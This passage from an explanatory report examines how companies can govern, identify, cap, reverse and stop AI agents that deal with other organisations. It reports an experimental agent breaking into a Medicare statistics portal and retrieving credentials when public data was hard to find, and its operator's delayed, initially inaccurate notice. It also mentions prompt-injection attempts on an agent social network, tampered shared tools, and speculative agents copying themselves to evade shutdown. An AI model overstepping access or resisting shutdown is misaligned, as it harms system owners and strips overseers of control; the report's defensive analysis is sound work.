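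| Reverse actions | Usually, from backups | Settings, yes; deleted data, only if a backup survives | Only with the partner's agreement | Rarely |
| Stop the agent | Yes | Yes, by cancelling its key | Yes, but not what it has already set in motion | Yes, but not what it has already set in motion |

The billing agent works in the first three columns within a few minutes. Wherever the agent acts, the company can record what it sends and receives and can shut it down. The company can much more easily lose the power to reverse what the agent has done. Reid and colleagues point out that once an agent has committed its company to a deal or passed data to another organisation, the company cannot undo this without the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure or a court, all of which are far slower than the agent.

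A company can recover some of the missing powers if it shares rules with the other organisations. In their August 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance. The level depends on the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents.

### One organisation governs every agent

Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, so it can apply every available control itself. This still holds if a supplier runs the model for it.

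New failures appear even here, because agents can mislead each other. In the refund that grew from $40 to $480, an error spread through careless handoffs. Another failure is false consensus, in which several agents agree on a wrong answer and the company takes their agreement as confirmation. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

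Without needing anyone's permission, the company can use models from different developers, hide each agent's answer from the others until all have responded, and check the final result against the user's original request.

But a company can easily believe it is at this level when it isn't. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to deal with customers or suppliers may be dealing with their agents instead. Suppose a company tests its customer service agent with people, who typically give up after two or three refusals. A customer's agent could rephrase the same refund request 500 times overnight. The two agents then form a larger system that nobody designed or tested, and the company governs only one of them.

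The same could happen with the billing agent's email. If an agent at the payment processor opens it, two agents will be arranging a refund, possibly without either company knowing. Offering agents a separate channel doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can still use the one meant for people without disclosing that it is an agent.

### Several organisations share rules

Under federated governance, organisations run their own agents but accept common rules. The members may write the rules together, or a platform may set them as a condition of taking part. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow a shared framework.

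Some of the new failures come from misunderstanding. For example, two companies may exchange orders on a form with a "deadline" field, which the seller takes to mean the day the goods leave the warehouse and the buyer takes to mean the day they arrive. The goods then arrive late, even though both agents filled in the form correctly.

Other failures come from competing interests. Pricing agents can settle on high prices without communicating, because each learns that rivals match any cut. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models, so the research shows that tacit collusion by machines is possible, but not how common it will be among today's agents. This failure is hard to control because sellers profit from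 the higher prices their customers pay, and so have little reason to look for it.

| Failure | What one company can do | What needs shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents interpret a term differently | Use forms with fixed fields | Common definitions of terms such as "delivery" |
| Sellers' agents settle on high prices | Review its own agent's prices and reasoning | Monitoring of prices across all sellers |
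| Agents use up a resource they share | Very little, since others take whatever it leaves | Quotas, or a charge for use |
| Malicious instructions spread between agents | Filter what its agent reads and limit its permissions | Monitored channels, and labels that show where data came from |
| Many buyers' agents switch supplier at once | Very little | Required delays before a deal takes effect |
| The companies' logs don't join up | Keep its own log | Shared identities and signed records |

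A signed record carries a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a particular key could have made. Once a company has signed its account of what its agent did, it can't secretly change that account later, but the signature doesn't prove that the account was true.

Shared rules also help only while agents stay where the rules apply. An agent may follow a link from another company's agent to a channel that no member monitors. The first agent's company can prevent this by letting the agent connect only to services on an approved list.

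### Nobody governs the whole

Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for settings where agents interact without common rules. A company still governs its own agent there, but it may not know whose agent is on the other side, what that agent is for, or whether the other party is an agent at all.

A company has trouble telling another agent's mistakes from attacks. An agent that gives a wrong delivery address may be faulty or may be trying to steal the goods. Agents are also easily misled by other agents. In one experiment that Reid and colleagues cite, adding a single persuasive, hostile agent to a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

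Harm can also reach a company through tools it shares with other companies. Many agents use tools from public directories, such as a currency converter or a product comparison service. If someone tampers with one of these tools, it can send malicious instructions along with the data to every agent that uses it, even at companies that have never dealt with each other. People who might notice the tampering are also writing a smaller share of the tools. The UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of tools on one widely used protocol in early 2025 and 62% a year later.

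Attempts to exploit agents in the open are common. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. Reid and colleagues also discuss two much more speculative risks, that agents could copy themselves and evade shutdown, and that groups of agents could capture the services others depend on. They acknowledge that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared services at scale.

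A company can run an agent outside its own systems in two ways. It can restrict the agent to a narrow task with few tools and a fixed procedure, and treat every party the agent deals with as a possible attacker. A retailer's product adviser can work this way, and the retailer can apply all the controls itself. Alternatively, the company can give the agent a broad role and have it deal mainly with parties that follow the same voluntary standards. This second approach depends on public services for identity and reputation, which are mostly immature, and on a way to halt failures that spread across many platforms, which no single operator can do now.

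Reid and colleagues stress that a company chooses its level when it decides where to deploy an agent. This is true of the agents a company sends out, but customers can make the choice for the company by sending agents to it.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government data portal in Australia. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

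OpenAI wanted the agent to use published statistics. When the agent struggled to find them, it gained non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI discovered this when it reviewed earlier activity after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

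| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
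| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

Services Australia owned the portal and held all five powers over it, but nothing in the timeline suggests that it had noticed the agent. The evidence came from the records of the agent's operator. An owner can easily miss an intrusion that doesn't disrupt its service, so it may depend on the agent's operator to report it.

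Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) says OpenAI waited nearly three months to disclose the breach. That period includes two separate failures. For up to 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, and for at least 29 days it knew and did not tell the agency. Better monitoring would have shortened the first delay, but OpenAI could have avoided the second just by emailing the agency.

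In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and its response. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the response was not good enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* (2026).

### What notice an owner is owed

The Medicare case suggests that the time limit for giving notice should run from when a company has good reason to believe that its agent got into someone else's system, because a full investigation can take months. European data protection law gives a company 72 hours to tell the regulator after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. That duty wouldn't have applied to a breach that exposed no personal records, but a similar deadline would have required OpenAI to notify the agency by 15 August,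 26 days before it did.

A notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI wrote at 2.42 a.m. to an address meant for tips from the public, and the agency's staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. OpenAI could have telephoned, but the agency shares the blame for the delay because it had set up the address to receive security warnings.

Owners need to know how the agent got in, when, what it read and what it changed, and they need corrections if the first account was wrong. OpenAI reported in its email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but said in its statement of 28 September that the model had retrieved some. An owner who learns that credentials have leaked should replace them at once. Unless OpenAI had corrected itself privately, the agency went 18 days without being told that the model had retrieved credentials.

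The argument against a broad reporting duty is that it could overwhelm system owners. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and agents fetch public pages constantly. The same review found that agents had downloaded apparently public statistics from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If companies reported every odd request, the people reading the reports would soon pay less attention to each one, as happens with approval fatigue.

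A sensible threshold would require notice when an agent obtains non-public access or changes something on the system. That would cover the Medicare portal but not the public downloads. A third case from the review is less clear. Agents used an exposed key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and OpenAI could not say how much of the information should have been accessible. Even so, the owner would probably want to know about the exposed key, and notifying them would take almost no effort.

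### Proving whose agent it is

If Services Australia had noticed strange requests in June, it would still have had to work out who was sending them. An outsider can use several kinds of evidence to identify the sender, but none of it is conclusive.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A label in the request that names the agent | Nothing, if the sender is lying | Everything |
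| A signature on the request | That the holder of a particular key sent it | Whether someone stole the key, and whom the agent acts for |
| A credential that links the agent to its principal | That an issuer vouched for the link | Whether the issuer checked properly, and whether the principal wanted this action |
| A passed test for being human | Not much, since capable agents increasingly pass such tests | Whether a person is there |

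Signatures are the most practical of these for websites. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The operator's software signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Web Bot Auth, one of the methods that Reid and colleagues recommend, works this way. A company can adopt it even if most websites don't yet check the signatures.

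To identify the company or person an agent acts for (its principal), a website needs confirmation from someone it trusts. The technical standards for credentials that confirm this are mature, but no widely trusted body issues them for agents. Reid and colleagues contrast this with Let's Encrypt, a free, automated service that issues the certificates websites use for encrypted connections. Let's Encrypt helped make encryption nearly universal, but nobody has the funding or the standing to run a similar service for agents.

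Withdrawing a credential is also difficult. Without a central service connected to everyone who might check the credential, the issuer can't tell them all that it is no longer valid. Issuers therefore make credentials expire quickly, which is inconvenient for an agent that runs for months.

The largest gap is in coverage, since a commercial platform can give identities to its own agents but an agent that someone runs at home may have no issuer. A website can therefore recognise agents that identify themselves with a signature, but an unsigned request could come from a person, an older program or an agent concealing what it is.

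One party can also present many identities, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose ten real customers rate a seller two out of five, and the seller then creates 90 agents that each give it a five. The average rises to 4.7. If the rating service knew that the 90 agents had one principal and counted their ratings as one, the average would be about 2.3. The attack takes little effort where agents are easy to create. On Moltbook, security researchers found only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 agents each.

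Even perfect proof of identity would not have prevented the Medicare breach. If each request had carried OpenAI's signature, though, the agency would have known whom to call, which might have saved weeks.

### A shared rulebook for purchases

Payment networks have an advantage in recognising agents because their rules already bind the companies involved. A card payment passes between the merchant, the merchant's bank (the acquirer) and the bank that gave the customer the card (the issuer). They all accept the network's rules, so none needs a separate contract with every other bank or shop.

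Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. It lets holders of Commonwealth Bank debit cards and Westpac credit cards authorise an agent to complete purchases. According to Reid and colleagues, the merchant, the acquirer and the issuer can each recognise that an agent made the transaction. Visa and the payments company Stripe launched similar services around the same time.

With an ordinary card payment, the issuer might not be able to tell that software entered the card number. If the issuer can recognise the agent, it can explain an unfamiliar purchase on the statement to the customer. But recognising the agent doesn't show that the customer wanted that purchase, since an agent authorised to book a flight can still book business class from the wrong city.

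A rulebook therefore has to cover what the parties agreed as well as who they are. Reid and colleagues describe controls that would together make up a fairly complete set of rules for a marketplace in which companies' agents buy from each other:

1. Members agree on the meaning of terms such as "place order", on standards of conduct, and on who will settle disputes.
2. The marketplace links every agent to a member that answers for it.
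3. Agents exchange offers in a fixed format, which the marketplace checks.
4. Before a deal, both agents send a structured statement of its terms, so that any difference shows up.
5. The deal takes effect only after a waiting period, during which a principal can step in.
6. Each member signs a record of what its own agents did.
7. Members report incidents to one another and test their agents together.

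They also give an example of what can go wrong without such rules. A company authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, someone realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's system. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes a deal above $10,000. The seller sees a valid agent from a real company and has no reason to doubt it.

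The buyer could have prevented this on its own by having its agent check the limit again before committing. Under the fourth and fifth rules, a person could also have seen the final terms and cancelled in time. The waiting period in effect lets the buyer reverse an order on a partner's platform, which it could not otherwise do. It also delays shipping and delivery, so a marketplace may want to reserve it for large orders.

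A platform can enforce rules like these by suspending an agent or a member, which is quicker than a lawsuit. But the platform also writes the rules, and members that depend on it have to accept them.

### Can a platform refuse agents?

A system's owner normally decides which actions it accepts, but it is less clear whether a website open to the public can refuse an agent acting for a customer. The leading dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose agent buys things on Amazon for its users. The dispute became public in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*).

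Amazon won a court order in March 2026 that temporarily barred Perplexity's AI shopping agent from Amazon's platform, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August. It found Amazon unlikely to succeed in arguing that the agent had "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes the court's concern that a ban would "impair consumer choice" and hold back "a nascent technology".

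Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, interprets the ruling to mean that the user accesses the site, not Perplexity. On this reading, the user is the principal, and a shopping agent is a tool, like a browser, that customers use to access their own accounts. The reasoning doesn't extend to an agent like the one in the Medicare breach, because no authorised user was behind its access.

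Rijo also goes further than the ruling by concluding that no statute lets retailers and publishers bar such agents. The court was deciding whether to keep a temporary ban while the case continued, and its finding concerned hacking laws. That finding does not oblige Amazon to serve agents, and Amazon can still try to block them technically. Whether Amazon's terms of use can forbid them is a separate question.

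Platforms have some good reasons to refuse agents. An agent can send far more requests than a person, and the platform has to deal with the consequences when an agent buys the wrong thing. But a large platform could also use safety as an excuse to shut out agents that compete with its own services, which would leave customers worse off. A ban is also likely to block the wrong agents. If a platform blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to make their agents look like people, and the platform can no longer tell which visitors are agents. Admitting agents that sign their requests and keep to a rate limit would give developers a reason to be open about them.

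### Contracts or public standards?

A company could try to obtain the powers it lacks by contract. It can require a cloud provider to keep logs for a year, a partner to report incidents within a day, and a supplier to disclose any agents it uses. The parties can agree on compensation and start next month, whereas a public standard may take years. Contracts also suit most of what companies do with agents now, since Reid and colleagues found that few companies had deliberately connected their agents to anyone else's.

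But a contract binds only those who sign it. An agreement between OpenAI and Services Australia would have covered the Medicare breach only if somebody had foreseen that a research task about skin medicines would lead to a break-in. Customers who send their own agents may accept terms of use without reading them, and an agent that hides its identity has not meaningfully accepted them.

Contracts between pairs of companies also multiply quickly. If 50 companies' agents all deal with each other, the companies would need 1,225 contracts (50 × 49 ÷ 2). With a shared rulebook, each company signs once, for a total of 50. A large cloud provider is also unlikely to rewrite its terms for one small customer.

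Some promises are also hard to keep without shared technical standards. Two companies can agree to trace every joint transaction, but if their suppliers identify agents in incompatible ways, they won't be able to match their logs. Reid and colleagues regard this kind of fragmentation among the big suppliers as an open problem.

Public standards have weaknesses too. A voluntary standard covers only those who adopt it, and the most troublesome agents are the least likely to do so. It also doesn't compensate anyone or make a company respond to messages. Reid and colleagues therefore look beyond technical standards to shared services and possible government funding, and they leave new laws to lawyers and regulators.

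The choice depends largely on whom a company's agents deal with. If they deal only with known providers and partners, the company can rely mostly on contracts and use a list of permitted systems to keep the agents within those contracts. An agent that researches the open web will reach systems whose owners have no contract with the company, so the company needs a way to detect intrusions and a person responsible for notifying the owners. Any company that serves the public will also receive other people's agents, whatever contracts it has signed, and it can't identify them reliably until enough of their developers adopt the same standard.

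## Limiting, reversing and stopping agent actions

Approvals, automated reviewers and permissions all rely on somebody recognising a harmful action when the agent requests it or anticipating it when writing the rules. Other safeguards can limit the damage even if nobody spots the harm beforehand. The table shows how a company could apply seven of them to the billing agent, using invented figures.

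| Safeguard | Use with the billing agent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on spending or volume | At most 20 refund requests and $1,000 a day | A single action within the cap does all the harm |
| Waiting period | Refund requests leave an hour after the agent writes them | Nobody looks during the hour |
| Staged release | A change to invoicing applies to 1% of customers for a day, then to everyone | The fault takes longer than a day to show |
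| Separate backup | A daily copy of the customer database that the agent's keys cannot open | The copy is incomplete, or nobody has practised restoring it |
| Delayed deletion | A deleted invoicing job stays recoverable for seven days | Nobody misses the job within seven days |
| Two-person approval | Two engineers approve any deletion of customer data | Both approve without reading |
| Withdrawal of credentials | The company cancels the agent's keys | The agent has already finished |

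A cap is the simplest of these because software can enforce it just by counting. Waiting periods and delayed deletion still need someone to notice a mistake, but they give that person more time and often a chance to see the effects, which is easier than predicting them from a command. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, the car rental firms found their bookings missing the next morning, well within the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added.

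Staged release works well for faults that appear quickly and affect many people, but it can miss others. Suppose a company has 10,000 customers, and a faulty change stops invoices for the 2% on annual plans. The first 100 customers to get the change will include about two on annual plans. If neither is due an invoice that day, the company will see no problem and release the change to everyone.

Two-person approval still depends on human judgement, so a company should reserve it for a few actions. Two people who each caught 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, would block only 31% (1 − 0.83²) if their errors were independent. Engineers who know the system and get one such request a month would probably do better. The rule also prevents an agent from deleting the data with a single key it happened to find, even if the approvers don't read requests carefully.

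### Undo, compensate or neither

The safeguards an action needs depend on what the company can do about it afterwards. An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects within a known time and at a known cost. It is compensable if nobody can undo it but a further action can make up for it, as a refund makes up for a wrong charge. If neither is possible, the action is irreversible.

According to *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system that blocks risky tool calls, researchers in automated planning call an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the starting state. But a company may not be able to carry out that sequence. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three stricter requirements: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent's principal must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have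 seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Many actions meet these requirements only until they reach another company.

| Action | While it affects only the company's own systems | Once another company's system is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database | Reversible, if a complete and current backup exists | Reversible only if the host kept a copy and restores it |
| Making a payment | Reversible while the payment waits in the company's own queue | Compensable, if the recipient returns the money |
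| Sending an email | Reversible while the email waits in the outgoing queue | Irreversible, though a correction may help |
| Disclosing a password | Compensable, by replacing the password | Irreversible, though replacing the password limits further harm |

A waiting period gives people time to review an agent's action while they can still stop it. A one-hour wait, for example, lets them cancel a payment or an email that would otherwise have left within a second.

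The password is the hardest of the four to classify. Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Replacing a leaked password prevents further use of it but doesn't undo anything someone has already done with it. If the password belongs to another company, only that company can replace it. A customer's leaked home address can't be made useless in this way.

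Waghmare and Sufi applied a more detailed version of this scheme to 536 agent tools, 333 of which only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 (57%) as irreversible and 31 as restorable. Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is far lower because it is a share of tool uses rather than of tools, and an agent may edit files hundreds of times for every email it sends.

The ratings are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were more severe. People can disagree about whether to count a notification that a change sends, or whether recovery needs a colleague's help. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme normally treats an unrated tool as irreversible, which is a sensible default.

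In one test, sorting actions this way did not reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless runs recorded by other researchers. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, nine more than a simple rule based on whether an action reads or writes.

### Restoring data without erasing later work

Even a working undo command can cause new damage. Suppose an agent corrupts some customer records at 9:00, and an engineer restores the 8:55 backup at noon. The restore fixes the corrupted records but also erases the records of all payments made since 8:55.

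Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small files and databases. When an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited another paragraph, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A method that compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit kept the colleague's work. If both had changed the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, undoing the agent's creation of a table also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. This returned the database to its original state, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row.

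Companies should therefore check whether anything has changed since the agent acted, and involve a person if it has. These tests were deliberately simple, with changes made one after another, but on a busy system someone may be writing to the database during the restoration.

### What research on undo has found

Few researchers have worked on how to reverse agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory and state, found some way of rolling back in 27 of 435 works. Even fewer had methods for undoing effects on the outside world, such as payments.

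*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can easily restore an agent's own state, because it only has to cut the conversation back to an earlier point. Reversing the agent's effects on the outside world is harder. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the conversation and the agent's working environment together, and keeps information from the failed attempt for the next one. That suits an agent working on files in a sandbox, but a sandbox checkpoint does not include records held in outside systems, such as a payment processor's.

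To handle effects outside the sandbox, several systems use the saga, a database technique from 1987 that pairs each step of a long job with a compensating step. If a later step fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) automates this for agents by looking for a compensating action for each tool call. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is dangerous because tools with irreversible effects, such as those that send email, also have no compensating action.

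The most detailed results come from *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which measured how well agents recover from faults partway through a task. It ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment, the receiving system made the requested change but its confirmation never arrived. Two small open models completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. With the fault, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could normally handle.

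The agents' usual mistake was to retry an action that might already have gone through. If an agent charges a customer $1,200 for a renewal and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, retrying charges the customer a second time. Agents that simply retried caused duplicates in 53.3% of runs. Two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better, with duplicates in 58.4%.

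A well-known remedy is for the agent's software to attach a unique label to each request, so that the receiving system can recognise a repeat and ignore it. With the commercial models, attaching labels raised recovery only from 21.5% to 33.2%, because just three of the 12 tasks involved a system that checked them. When Sah and colleagues made every system check the labels, recovery rose to 97.2% and the duplicates disappeared. A company that adds labels to its agent's requests still depends on the system's owner to make the system check them.

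The timing of the fault also mattered a great deal. The table shows how often the commercial models recovered on four multi-step tasks.

| When the fault occurred | Agent retries | Agent checks the system first, then retries |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

Checking first helps when the agent only needs to learn whether the change went through. If the change was partly made, the agent also needs a way to finish or reverse it, which it lacked on three of the four tasks.

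All of these systems were simulated, and Sah and colleagues added the check-first method after their main study. The tests were also easier in one respect than handling real mistakes, because the agent received an error when something went wrong. The billing agent received no error when it switched off the wrong job, so it had no reason to attempt a recovery.

### How much an agent can do before it stops

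When a company can't undo an agent's actions, it needs to limit how many there are. A simple formula gives the number of actions an agent completes between going wrong and stopping:

actions completed = action rate × (detection time + stopping time)

Suppose a faulty agent requests 20 wrong refunds a minute and someone notices after 15 minutes. The company tells its login service to stop issuing tokens to the agent, but the current token remains valid for another 60 minutes. (Many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they keep accepting it until it expires.)

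| Arrangement | Calculation | Wrong refunds | Cost at $40 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lasts another 60 minutes | 20 × (15 + 60) | 1,500 | $60,000 |
| Token lasts another 5 minutes | 20 × (15 + 5) | 400 | $16,000 |
| Every system rejects the token at once | 20 × (15 + 0) | 300 | $12,000 |
| Hard cap of 100 refunds | Reached after 5 minutes | 100 | $4,000 |

With a five-minute token, the agent issues 300 of the 400 refunds before anyone notices, so faster alerts would help more than an even shorter token. The hard cap stops the agent after 100 refunds, ten minutes before anyone notices, and the total would be the same if nobody noticed for days.

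The cap works only if it applies to all copies of the agent combined. Ten copies with a cap of 100 each can make 1,000 refunds. Software that the agent can't change has to keep the count, preferably in the system that receives the requests. A cap on the number of actions doesn't limit their size, and a single request can delete a database. The company also needs a cap on value, and separate protection for the few actions that can each do great harm.

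Withdrawing an agent's credentials doesn't stop everything it has started. A sub-agent may have its own token, emails may be waiting in a queue, and a scheduled job that the agent created will run at midnight whether or not the agent still has access. To stop the agent completely, someone has to find and cancel these too.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The share trading industry has overseen software without approving each action for longer than any other industry. Trading firms' software sends orders far faster than anyone could read them, so the firms rely on limits, monitoring and the ability to stop the software.

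Knight Capital, a US broker, is an example of what can happen without such controls. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. In July 2012, Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that had once activated the old code.

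On the morning of 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old code. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that counted filled shares and never retested the code, so it didn't stop once it had filled each order. In about 45 minutes, the server's orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither was connected to anything that could stop the orders. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. Senior staff saw the positions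 growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so new orders activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In the exposure formula, Knight's rate was about 89,000 trades a minute. Even if Knight had stopped the trading after five minutes, it would have made about 440,000 unwanted trades. At that rate, only an automatic limit can keep the number small.

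### The rules for automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), almost two years before Knight's losses. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. The controls must also block orders that have the wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates. Each year, the broker must review its controls and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, and the SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

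European rules cover testing and stopping in more detail. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to test its trading software away from the live market and to have a designated person authorise its release. Several of its other duties have a natural equivalent for agents.

| Duty of a European trading firm | Possible equivalent for the billing agent |
|---|---|
| Set limits on the price, value and number of orders before deployment | Set limits on the value and number of refunds before the agent starts work |
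| Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person re-enables it | Suspend the agent after 20 refunds until the head of billing re-enables it |
| Generate an alert within five seconds of unusual activity | Alert the owner when the agent's refund rate doubles |
| Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Be able to cancel every queued email and refund request at once |
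| Be able to shut down without disrupting the market | Be able to stop the agent without leaving invoices half-changed |

A firm can use this power to cancel only orders that have not yet led to a trade, just as the billing company can stop an email only before it leaves the queue.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member sends per second. Exchanges must also be able to suspend a member and cancel its unexecuted orders, according to the text published by Better Regulation. The exchange's limits may still work if a member's own limits fail. Similarly, a payment processor could protect its customers by capping the refunds it accepts from each company in a day.

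### Whether the rules have worked

The evidence is mixed, and none of it comes from comparing markets with and without the rules. Successful blocks also attract little attention, so the known cases are mostly failures.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' controls in 2024 after a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022. It found that most firms had built such controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, lists recurring faults in its *Market Access Rule* guidance but doesn't say how many firms had them. Some firms set limits at unreasonable levels, checked each system separately without looking at the total, or relied on a supplier's controls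 they didn't understand.

Citigroup's controls stopped only part of a mistaken order in May 2022. A trader in its London-based business meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The controls blocked $255 billion of it, according to the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator. The other $189 billion went to software designed to sell the shares gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion. The gradual pace probably limited the damage, much as staged release does, but the software still sold 24 times what the trader had intended. The FCA fined the firm almost £28 million.

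Citigroup had also relied on warnings that a trader could dismiss. The order produced 711 alerts in one pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling, according to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them. Citigroup had no hard block, which a trader can't override, on the total value of an order. ESMA now expects firms to have hard blocks that traders can't get around by splitting a large order into small ones.

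These cases support automatic limits over warnings, but they don't show that the same limits would work as well for agents. Every share order has a price and a quantity, so software can add up a thousand orders and compare the total with a limit. It can't add up an email, a deleted file and a new access right in the same way. Trading firms can also base their limits on years of similar orders, whereas an agent may get a new kind of task each day. Finally, a firm can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, as Knight did at a cost of $460 million, but it can't make people forget a customer's medical history after an agent has disclosed it.

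The comparison is closest for agents that issue refunds, buy advertising or send messages in bulk. A company can count these actions and knows roughly how many to expect.

### Stopping an agent halfway

One objection to kill switches is that stopping an agent can do more harm than letting it finish. Suppose an agent is moving customers from an old billing program to a new one. If it stops after adding a customer to the new program but before removing them from the old one, both programs will bill the customer. If it removes the customer first and stops before adding them to the new program, neither will. Such a state is hard to repair. Sah and colleagues found that agents that simply retried never recovered from a partial change.

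Trading regulators have dealt with the same problem. European trading firms must plan how to manage outstanding orders after a shutdown. ESMA wants firms to be able to withdraw every order with a single decision, but it also recommends gradual procedures that limit disruption.

A company can stop an agent in two ways. In an orderly stop, the harness gives the agent no new tasks, lets it finish or reverse the current step, and then withdraws its keys. In an emergency stop, the company withdraws the keys immediately, even if this leaves work half-finished. An emergency stop is justified if an agent is sending wrong refunds at $800 a minute, because an engineer can repair one unfinished refund in an hour. An orderly stop is enough if the agent is working correctly but has reached its daily cap.

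Designers can also make interruptions less harmful by dividing the work so that it is safe to stop between steps. The migration agent could move one customer at a time and record each completed move, so that a stop leaves at most one customer in an uncertain state. Staff should rehearse both kinds of stop, because improvising under pressure can make things worse, as it did at Knight.

### Small actions that pass under every cap

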